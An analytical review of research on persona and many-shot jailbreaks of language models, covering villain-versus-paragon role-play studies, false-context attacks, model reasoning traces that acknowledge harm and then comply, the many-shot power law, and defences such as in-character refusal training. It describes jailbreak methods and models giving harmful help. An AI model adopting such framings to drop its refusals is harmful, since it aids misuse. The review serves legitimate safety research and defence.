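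The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses testers who adjust their attacks. It had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the time an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. Some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

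### Refusals by the model and blocking by filters

A commercial AI system can stop a harmful answer in more than one place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses. If such a filter blocks an answer that the model would have given, the persona has still changed the model's behaviour. Tests of the model without its filters are therefore the most informative about whether it adopts a character's values.

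OpenAI publishes some results of this kind. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra's high scores there don't come only from training against the same attacker.

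Without outside filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak when they tested it through OpenAI's public interface, where outside filters can also operate. The two tests used different attacks and standards of success, so the gap doesn't measure what the filters add. But a user who found Sol almost impossible to jailbreak through that interface could easily overestimate how reliably the model itself refuses.

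Anthropic released the same model in two forms, which allows a closer comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 is public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The public version could therefore be well defended even though the underlying model had become slightly worse at handling harmful requests.

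The distinction can also affect what people call a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed, shortly after Fable 5's launch, to have broken the model with a prompt. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Firmer values in the default assistant are probably not the whole reason newer models resist harmful personas, because their defences are uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. An assistant with generally firmer values should be harder to move on both. The Institute attributes differences like these largely to how much effort companies have put into defending particular areas, and notes that some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance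 to attack (R² = 0.097). So a low attack success rate on weapons requests is poor evidence that a model would resist a persona that changes its opinions or advice.

### Attacks that keep the assistant and change the story

Many of the attacks that still work don't ask for a harmful character. In the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 that Franco published, the model accepted a respectable purpose for the request, such as security training or informing parents, and then helped. The default assistant might well approve of these purposes if they were real, so the attacker's false account could produce harmful help without changing the model's values. The respectable framing might instead make a refusal less likely whether or not the model believes it, and Franco's examples don't show which explanation is right.

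Anthropic's tests point to the same weakness, with Mythos 5.1 accepting claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the operators of an espionage campaign had got Claude's help by claiming to have a legitimate security role. They requested a benign role but gave Claude a false context.

This danger to benign personas is different from displacement. A Socratic tutor who believes a student has already handed in the homework may see no reason to withhold the answers. Likewise, a model imitating a trusted researcher could keep the researcher's values and still help with something the researcher would reject, if someone lied to it about the work's purpose. Testing whether the model stays in character would not detect the problem, because the real researcher might have believed the same lie.

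## Experiments that vary how moral the character is

If role-play weakens refusals only because the prompts are long and unusual, asking a model to play Superman should weaken them about as much as asking it to play the Joker. Shah and colleagues couldn't test this because they used only characters likely to give harmful answers. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman and Hermione Granger, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Han Solo, and villains such as Voldemort and the Joker.

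They gave each character five harmful tasks from a pool of 60, which made 400 cases. A language model picked tasks that suited the story and that the character could plausibly carry out, and people reviewed the matches. Eight models received each case in three forms: the task alone, the task with the persona added, and the task rewritten as a scene in the character's world. GPT-4o mini graded the answers and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 200 (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). None of the eight models came from Anthropic, and the only OpenAI model was the small, open GPT-OSS-20B, so the results may not hold for the best-defended systems.

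### Heroes lower compliance and villains raise it

With no persona, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers on 58% of the tasks. The rate was probably this high partly because the tasks already used persuasion, such as appeals to logic or authority. The high baseline is useful because a character can lower the rate as well as raise it.

| Character Qwen3-32B played | Harmful answers, persona added to the task | Harmful answers, task rewritten as a scene |
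|---|---|---|
| Paragon | 40% | 16% |
| Flawed but good | 40% | 27% |
| Egoist | 77% | 84% |
| Villain | 90% | 86% |

Adding a paragon character cut the compliance rate from 58% to 40%, and adding a villain raised it to 90%. Rewriting the task as a scene widened the gap between the two from 50 to 70 percentage points, entirely because the paragons complied even less.

All eight models complied less often when the task included the persona of a moral paragon than when it included no persona. That is hard to explain if any elaborate role weakens refusals. The refusals alone don't prove that the models acquired the paragon's scruples, but compliance clearly depended on who the character was. The models did adopt the character's values in the weakest sense, which is answering the requests that the character would answer.

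Qin and colleagues matched tasks to characters, so the villains might have received easier ones. They checked this with Qwen3-32B, which complied with 60% of each set of tasks when given no persona. They also swapped the two sets. Paragons still complied with only 18% of the villains' tasks, while villains complied with 59% of the paragons' tasks, the same rate as with their own. However, 59% is no higher than the rate with no persona, and it is far below the villains' rates in the main experiment. The paper warns against merging the two sets of figures, but the discrepancy remains. The swap is therefore good evidence that playing a paragon makes the model refuse more, but much weaker evidence that playing a villain makes it refuse less.

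Qin and colleagues also separate the effect of identity (the change from adding a persona to the task) from the effect of the scenario (the further change from rewriting the task as a scene). For villains, identity mattered more than the scenario. Adding the persona raised Qwen3-32B's rate by 32 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 29, while adding the scene lowered Qwen's by 4 and raised DeepSeek's by 9. The researchers conclude that scenes generally amplify the effect of identity, but the results for individual models are mixed. For paragons, the scene lowered compliance in five models and raised it in three.

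CoSER-8B, a model specialised for role-play, is the clearest exception. Adding a persona left its rate at 3% or below, whatever the character's morals. The scenes raised it to 40% for villains but also to 12% for paragons, compared with 4% with no persona. In this model, the elaborate framing seems to have weakened refusals somewhat by itself, as one would expect if refusal is a habit that can fail in unfamiliar contexts.

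### Egoists comply as often as villains

As the characters became less moral, compliance rose most between flawed but good characters and egoists. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of harmful answers in the rewritten scenes was 16% for paragons, 26% for flawed but good characters, 64% for egoists and 63% for villains. The increase from flawed but good characters to egoists was 57 points for Qwen3-32B and 43 for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 25 points in six of the eight models.

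Villains like the Joker set out to hurt people, unlike egoists like Han Solo, so a model that took on its character's aims should help with harm more often as a villain than as an egoist. Some models had little room for an increase. Qwen3-32B, for example, already complied with 84% of requests as an egoist. Llama 3.1 70B had more room, but it complied less often as a villain (57%) than as an egoist (76%). With only the persona added, it complied with 36% of requests as a villain, compared with 56% with no persona. Perhaps an openly evil description triggers some of the model's refusal training. For most of the models, compliance seems to depend on whether the character has scruples that would rule out the request, and malice adds little.

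### What the models wrote before complying

Four of the eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qin and colleagues examined these reasoning traces for clues to why the models complied when they played villains. They used GPT-4o mini to check each trace for an acknowledgement that the request was harmful, illegal or against safety policy, and for a justification for complying.

The list of possible justifications came from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people excuse harmful acts while still thinking well of themselves. Moral justification was by far the most common in the traces. Bandura uses the term for presenting harm as serving a higher purpose, while Qin and colleagues apply it to reasoning that the model must comply to stay true to its character.

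| Model playing villains | Gave a harmful answer | Noted the risk in its trace | Justified complying as loyalty to the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% |

The paper's most prominent claim is that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model identified the harm in its trace and then gave this justification. The data don't support that claim as worded. The average for the four models is 73.2%. The 92% figure matches Qwen3-32B alone, or the average of the three models that usually complied. That figure also appears to be a share of all villain cases, including refusals. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, complied in only about four of its roughly 100 cases but gave the justification in about 17.

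A model can justify itself "after" identifying the harm only in cases where it identified the harm. Out of 100 villain cases, Qwen3-32B complied in 86 and noted the risk in 66, so it did both in 52 to 66 cases, or 60% to 77% of the successful jailbreaks. The same calculation gives 57% to 76% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 38% to 74% for Qwen3-8B. In most successful jailbreaks of the two larger models, the model noted that the request was harmful and then answered it anyway.

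The justification is less closely tied to compliance. Qwen3-8B gave it in 94% of villain cases but complied in only 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of cases the model argued for complying in its trace and still refused. The grader's criterion was fairly broad and may often have counted traces in which the model was only working out how to play the part.

The traces may not show the models' real reasons. Qin and colleagues gave another judge only the traces, and it correctly predicted whether the model would comply 93.5% of the time. But a model might decide to comply for some other reason, perhaps a tendency to follow instructions, and then write a trace that rationalises the choice. Such a trace would predict the answer just as well. Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote no trace, also complied far more often as an egoist than as a flawed hero, so the pattern doesn't depend on a written justification.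 A better test would delete or reverse the justification partway through the trace and let the model continue. If it complied as often as before, the justification was probably not the cause.

If we take the traces at face value, they read more like an actor's reasoning than a villain's. In the paper's example of a justification, a model reasons that it must provide something to remain faithful to its role. Someone playing the Joker might think that, especially if they had doubts about the script, but the Joker himself wouldn't. This suggests that the default assistant's view of the request persists but is overridden by the instruction to stay in character. That would fit the finding in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that internal recognition of harm stays high while its link to refusal weakens.

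### Training a model to refuse in character

Qin and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a defence, MD-Shield. They took cases in which role-play had produced a harmful answer and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as a good refusal with a reasoning trace. In the trace, the character is tempted to comply to stay consistent, considers whether the request could cause real harm, and rejects consistency as a reason to comply. The refusal must stay in character and not mention AI or safety policies. For example, a thief might decline out of professional pride, and a villain because petty crime is beneath him. The character still answers requests that are harmful only within the fiction, such as one for a magic spell.

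The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, mixed with some ordinary role-play. On new cases with familiar characters, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. It also fell from 14.2% to 4.8% on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, and from 40.7% to 6.0% on a set of persuasive requests. For characters absent from the training data, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, but this evidence is much weaker because, with 16 characters and five tasks each, the difference is about three answers.

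MD-Shield's advantage is mainly that it stays in character when it refuses. A rival defence, RealSafe-R1, had lower rates of harmful answers on four of the five test sets. On the role-play portion of the SORRY-Bench benchmark, though, MD-Shield produced the fewest harmful answers (2.3%) and kept a role fidelity of 0.91 out of 1. Another rival, STAR-1, was nearly as safe at 2.7%, but its fidelity was only 0.43 because it tended to drop the character and refuse like a generic assistant. The fidelity scores should be treated with some caution, because untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 in one part of the paper and 0.39 in another, on similar cases.

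A villain who can always find his own reason to decline is slightly strange, because he still speaks like a villain but makes the same decisions as the default assistant. The training therefore shows that developers can separate how a character speaks from what it agrees to do. Instructing Llama 3.1 8B to notice and refute justifications for harmful answers was less effective, reducing those answers only from 44.3% to 35.5%.

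### How well models play villains

The four moral levels come from Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, who studied how convincingly models portray each kind of character. They used 800 characters, 200 per level, drawn from 325 fictional scenes. Each model received a character's profile and the opening of a scene, with an instruction to act the part, and continued the story. A grading model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The final score was:

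S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the total of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Including T compensates for the greater number of chances to go wrong in longer performances.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three quarters of the decline came between flawed heroes and egoists, the same step where compliance jumped in the jailbreak experiment. The total decline of 0.59 is consistent but not enormous. One extra minor slip per performance would lower a score by about as much, and so would speaking four fewer turns.

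Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which discourages the behaviour that a convincing villain needs. They point out that Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the top for general conversation but between 10th and 16th of 18 for playing villains. This is weak evidence, because models differ in many other ways. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower as villains than as paragons, but Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Max dropped almost as much under the same conditions (0.72 and 0.71). Letting models reason before responding didn't help them play villains.

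The analysis of individual traits is more informative. According to Yi and colleagues, models struggle most with traits like deceit and manipulation, which conflict directly with training to be honest and helpful. Among villains, hypocritical and deceitful characters had average penalties of 3.55 and 3.54, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. But manipulative villains averaged 3.39, only slightly worse than cruel ones, so the evidence is stronger for deceit than for manipulation. Loyal villains had an even higher penalty, 3.74, though there were only 23 of them. Loyalty doesn't obviously conflict with safety training, so something else must make some of these characters difficult.

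In one scene that Claude Opus 4.1 played poorly, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the best villain player in the study, wrote a tense exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. Claude had them shouting insults and threats at each other, and it lost 16 points, while GLM-4.6 lost eight. Claude did write unpleasant characters, but it made them openly aggressive when they should have been cunning.

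*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety-training explanation more directly. Five open models played 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and every model did worse with the immoral ones. One of the two benchmarks includes control of toxicity in its criteria, which may explain part of the gap there. On the other, which used longer scenes with several characters, the gap ranged from 5.9 to 9.2 points, with average scores between roughly 19 and 45. Rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered the scores of two models by about 20 points each. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference, so models probably don't play villains badly just because their training data contains less about them.

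Jun and colleagues also compared a model before and after preference training, in which developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The gap between its scores for moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. On character fidelity alone, the score for immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while the score for moral ones rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. Preference training therefore seems to make immoral characters harder to play, although part of the gap existed before it.

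### Permission to help without the villain's judgement

Models can readily do what a villain would allow and still play villains badly, because the two kinds of experiment have different criteria for success. In a jailbreak experiment, the villain succeeds by giving a clear and useful answer, which is what the default assistant does best. But a faithfully played villain might well lie to the person asking, demand something in return, or send them away.

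Some of the deductions in the scene with Maeve and Erawan illustrate the difference. Claude lost five points because Maeve gave away a key's location too easily, and four more because Erawan disclosed sensitive family history. Neither schemer would have volunteered these things, but a jailbreak grader counts it as a success when a villain volunteers dangerous information.

The simplest explanation is that models treat the villain role as permission to comply with harmful requests, while staying as helpful as an assistant. This would also explain why egoists and villains comply about equally often, since neither has scruples that forbid the request and the model is willing to help in both roles. Yi and colleagues' results only partly support adoption in the second sense, speaking as the character would, because the model can imitate the villain's manner and hostility but is worse at the calculation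 behind them. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar gap with historical figures. Llama 3.3 70B never got the identity in its system prompt wrong, but its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, averaged only 59 out of 100 for being in character.

Evidence about the third sense, judging other matters as the character would, has to come from choices. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's interests conflicted with ordinary ethics. The roles were mostly everyday ones, such as a trade compliance officer deciding whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. The models sided with the role in 13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 59% (GPT-4.1) of dilemmas, and only five did so more than half the time.

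These rates may understate how far the models adopted their roles, because GPT-4o wrote the role's values specifically to oppose the ethical ones, and a model could reasonably think that a real compliance officer would report the problem. Still, the contrast with the jailbreak results suggests that a role may have less influence when no user is asking for harm. When a user asks a model playing a villain for something harmful, its training to do as users ask also favours complying. In the dilemmas, nobody asks for the unethical option, and the models usually don't choose it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different roles and mostly different models.

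The story experiments by Zhang and colleagues included more extreme choices. When a persona called for crossing a line by force, threats, theft or deception, the character did so 80% of the time. Without the persona, the character still crossed the line 66% of the time, so the persona added only 14 percentage points. The character did something milder than the persona called for in a fifth of the cases where it called for crossing a line, compared with 3% of the cases where it called only for pressing a point.

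The plots changed too. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only seven of the 240 versions played out by models ended with anyone achieving a goal. Characters kept their ambitions but avoided irreversible steps. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' versions the story ends without her accepting or refusing.

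### Whether anything lasts after the role ends

None of these experiments tests adoption in the fourth sense, where the character's judgements persist after the role ends. Any lasting effect of a prompted persona could only come from text left in the conversation, and most evidence on the effects of such text concerns identity and factual answers.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* examined AI agents that seemed to have recovered after losing their persona prompt. These agents spoke as the persona in the first person in only 1 of 18 sessions, compared with 17 of 17 sessions where the prompt was still in place. This suggests that an identity can disappear quickly once its prompt is gone, although the character's opinions might remain.

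A case in *The Assistant Axis* also suggests that models can recover from a persona. A measure of the open model Qwen's internal activity showed that a persona jailbreak had moved it away from its default assistant character. The measure gradually returned to its normal range as the user asked for ordinary how-to explanations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas fade towards the model's usual behaviour over long dialogues, even while the persona prompt remains.

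In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models without a persona still crossed lines often. The character's values may have persisted, because the researchers had kept the character's name and memories and the story so far. But the situation might also have called for drastic action from any character. When GPT-5.5 played whole stories without personas, it first inferred what the characters were like from the earlier scenes, then matched them less and less as the story went on.

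Outside role-play, there is clearer evidence that earlier text can keep influencing a model after an instruction to disregard it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models were then told to answer factually. Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, the measured leftover influence averaged 0.303. It was −0.007 after neutral conversations of the same length, so length alone didn't cause the effect. A villain's speeches might similarly influence a model's later moral judgements, but pressure to accept a false fact is different from playing a part, and the model may treat a finished performance as fiction.

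A direct test would be fairly easy because the existing benchmarks include moral paragons as well as villains. Researchers could have Qwen3-32B play each kind of character and compare its moral views afterward. This would separate the lasting influence of the villain's values from the effects of role-play itself.

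## Experiments that fill the context with examples

The heroes and villains in the previous experiments all came with descriptions. A model's behaviour can also change when its context contains no character description, only examples of how an assistant has answered other questions. If the model then takes on a character's values, it must have inferred the character from those answers.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the founding study of this kind. At the start of 2023, most models could take in about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a long essay. Within about a year, some could take in several novels, so an attack could include hundreds of examples instead of the handful used earlier. A model with no harmlessness training wrote the examples, each of which paired a harmful question with a compliant answer. The researchers put up to 256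 of these in the prompt and then asked a new question.

Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Examples in the context | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 examples. Eliciting insults took far fewer examples. After about eight that showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time.

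The variety of the examples mattered a lot. When the final question was about deception, examples drawn only from discrimination didn't work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. Character selection explains this, because a long run of bigoted answers could come from either a bigot or someone who will answer anything, and only a varied set points clearly to someone who will answer anything. But a model that was just learning a pattern of answering would also generalise further from varied examples.

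### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of the examples follows a simple formula:

−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is an average over many questions. The left-hand side measures how unlikely the answer is. C sets how high it starts, α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is the level it can't fall below. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, with C setting the line's height and α its steepness.

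The following invented numbers show how it works. They are for a one-word answer, because any exact wording of a long answer is improbable even for a model that complies every time. The first column of probabilities uses C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples | Probability of the harmful answer | With C doubled | With α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% | 12% |
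| 256 | 69% | 47% | 22% |

If a defence doubles C, an attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result, so reaching 69% takes 1,024 examples instead of 256. If a defence halves α, reaching 69% takes 65,536 examples. A defence that only raises C will eventually fail as context windows grow, whereas one that brings α close to zero should work at any context length.

The same kind of curve appeared in six question-answering tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and commonsense reasoning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had a larger α on many tasks, so they learned both useful and harmful behaviour from fewer examples. These results are decent evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning from harmful examples.

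The power law isn't evidence that the model infers a character, because Anil and colleagues show that a toy model with no representation of a speaker can produce one. One component of the toy model averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average settles down, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Real models, which follow the power law, also learn more slowly than the simple odds calculation for two characters predicts. In that calculation, each further example would halve the remaining doubt once the permissive character was well ahead.

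### Training against the examples

Ordinary safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged. The same happened when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically on attacks of up to ten examples, each attack followed by a harmless answer. In both cases, the models became less likely to give a harmful answer with no examples, but each additional example had about the same effect as before. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that the targeted training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

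A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported a more encouraging result for Llama 3.1 8B. The training set had about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal. Half of these attacks used made-up labels for the two speakers in their examples. Before this training, with 48 examples of an insulting assistant in the context, 3% or 4% of the model's answers were appropriate, depending on the judge. After training, 97% to 100% were appropriate. The curve also flattened substantially, and on some datasets it no longer fell.

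The paper attributes the difference from the earlier study to the made-up labels. But the paper's model was small and could take in only 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions the curve still sloped, and the paper projects that jailbreaks would begin again at around 256 examples if the model could take in that many. So for that dataset, the training may also have only delayed jailbreaks, though by many more examples.

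The trained Llama learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests. Anil and colleagues had worried that a defence against bad examples might damage a model's ability to learn from good ones, but that didn't happen here. If this carries over to larger models, a developer can train a model to learn tasks from its context without letting the context change which requests it answers.

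### Why a short warning can outweigh 205 examples

Changing the prompt had a bigger effect than retraining in Anil and colleagues' experiments. With 205 examples of deception in the context, putting warnings before and after them cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. (The table above gives 72.7% for the same category and number of examples, so the starting rate evidently varied between runs.) Putting examples of refusals before the attack lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers didn't measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

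This is hard to explain if a model just adds up evidence about who is speaking. A few sentences of warning shouldn't outweigh 205 examples, especially when actual refusals barely helped. The warning may change what the examples are evidence of. If an attacker wrote the dialogue, it is evidence about the attacker and doesn't settle what the assistant's character is. A more ordinary explanation is that the warning is an instruction to be careful and the model follows it.

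### Harmless filler

If examples work by revealing a compliant speaker, harmless text of the same length shouldn't weaken refusals much. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on open Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and then made 50 clearly harmful requests.

Filling the context with harmless questions and answers led the Llama models to give harmful answers more often than filling it with harmful examples did. Repeating a single harmless exchange also worked, as did meaningless dummy text. The success rate depended mainly on the total length of the context, whether that length held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that long contexts weaken safety training whatever they contain. We would expect this if refusal is a habit that fails in unfamiliar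 conditions.

A critic might be reluctant to rely on this evidence alone, because the main experiments also included an instruction that assigned the model a role.

When a plainly safe instruction replaced the role instruction, the models resisted until the context was nearly full. The filler may therefore have weakened their resistance to the role, and the role may then have led them to comply. The harmful examples came from public datasets that developers could have used in safety training, which might explain why they were less effective than harmless ones.

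Length can't fully explain the earlier study's results either, because the content of the examples clearly mattered. Claude 2.0 resisted large numbers of examples about discrimination when the final question was about deception, but complied after the same number of varied examples. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence about how some open models behave under a role instruction than about many-shot jailbreaking in general. Kim and colleagues also didn't test a context full of refusals.

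### Personality questionnaires

Most of these tests measure whether a model answers a harmful request, but the personality questionnaires come closer to measuring values. Anil and colleagues filled the context with yes-or-no answers typical of a malevolent person, then asked the model about a new statement from the same questionnaire. One of the statements is about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants.

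With more than 128 examples, all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. Claude 2.0 did the same for narcissism, Machiavellianism, seeking resources, and believing that the ends justify the means.

Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires from the same collection, in which the persona's answer is "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model can't succeed by repeating one word. But it could succeed by reversing the answers it would normally give, without any idea of what a psychopath is like. The scrambled financial labels showed that these models can learn arbitrary reversals. Neither study asked the "psychopathic" models for advice or had them make a decision. The questionnaires show that examples can change what a model professes on one theme, but not that the model would judge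 unrelated matters as a psychopath would.

### Where the tipping point falls

Bigelow and colleagues' belief-updating formula also covers activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. In full, the formula is:

log odds of the persona = b + gN^(1−a) + sm

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, g is the strength of their evidence, and a is the discount for additional examples. The strength of the steering is m, and s is how much the model responds to it. The persona overtakes the default when the log odds reach zero, which happens at:

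N* = [−(b + sm)/g]^(1/(1−a))

With invented values of b = −6, g = 1 and a = 0.5, and no steering, the tipping point is 36 examples. The persona's probability is 12% at 16 examples, 27% at 25, 73% at 49 and 88% at 64, so most of the change happens over a fairly short range. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the tipping point to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. If post-training lowered b to −12 and changed nothing else, the tipping point would be 144. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning results show the same pattern, in that the attack needed more examples but each one still made it more likely to succeed.

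Across five personas, the predicted and observed tipping points in Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.97. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, so the predictions interpolated between curves they had already measured. Predicting the tipping point for a new persona or a much larger model would be considerably harder.

The formula and the power law have different shapes, but each fits its own data well over the range tested. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is inferring a psychopathic character or a rule for answering yes and no.

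### Bad financial advice and unrelated questions

A better test is whether narrow examples change a model's answers on other subjects. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and first saw it in fine-tuned models, such as the one trained on insecure code. Afonin and colleagues then reported that examples in the context could also cause it, without changing the model's parameters. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

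Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this independently in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, with the next answer left open. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. They repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of examples about money and ten about extreme sports.

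After the financial examples, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were coherent and clearly harmful, compared with 0.6% after the documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers, and people who didn't know which condition an answer came from found a similar gap. On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime, the rates were only slightly lower, at 28.6% after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples.

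The researchers also asked 35 new questions, again unrelated to the examples. One came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, Gemini's advice was to cut off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it was to learn a few phrases of the language and gradually build a community. No prompt had described a reckless adviser, so this result is the closest in these experiments to the third meaning of adopting values, where the model judges unrelated matters as the character would.

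However, the effect depended heavily on how the advice was presented. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini one set of financial advice in several forms:

| Form of the advice | Broadly harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Examples with the next answer left open | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Examples labelled as ones to avoid | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
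| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The log's very small effect is surprising, because a record of the assistant's earlier answers should be excellent evidence if Gemini were inferring what kind of assistant it is. Putting the advice into real earlier turns of the conversation also had little effect, with rates of 4.8% for finance and 1.0% for sports. The prompt seems to have needed either an explicit request to continue or an unfinished pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce much the same results. When they told Gemini to continue in the manner of safe advice, it gave no harmful answers.

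Grok 4.1 behaved more as character selection would predict. When told to continue in the same manner, it gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared in the assistant's own earlier turns, but only 1.0% of the time if the advice came from an external tool. Character selection predicts a gap like this because text from a tool isn't evidence about the assistant. Gemini followed the examples from both sources. The difference for Grok is large, but it rests on three sets of examples and fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

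In the fixed-example comparison, a description of a misaligned persona with no examples produced harmful answers more often than the examples did (68.8% versus 41.4% for finance, and 42.2% versus 23.4% for sports).

### Newer models and longer runs of examples

Many current models don't show this effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no broadly harmful answers in Liu and colleagues' screening test. With only 32 answers in each condition, the test could easily have missed a rate of a few percent, but it would almost certainly have detected a rate like Gemini's. Several older open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

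Adding examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini. Harmful answers stayed at about 40% with two to eight financial examples, then fell to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. Both the power law and the belief-updating formula predict that harmful answers will increase with more examples. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice looks more like an attack, which Gemini has been trained to recognise. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this comparison, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the drop.

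A short message could undo the effect completely, much like the warnings in the earlier study. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini prompts that told it to continue the bad advice, 40% to 56% of its answers were harmful. They also tested the same user message with a system prompt, which has more authority, saying that the material was untrusted evidence. The rate fell to zero in all four comparisons, each with 105 answers. But the researchers didn't test attacks designed to get around the system prompt.

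### A character or a pattern of answers

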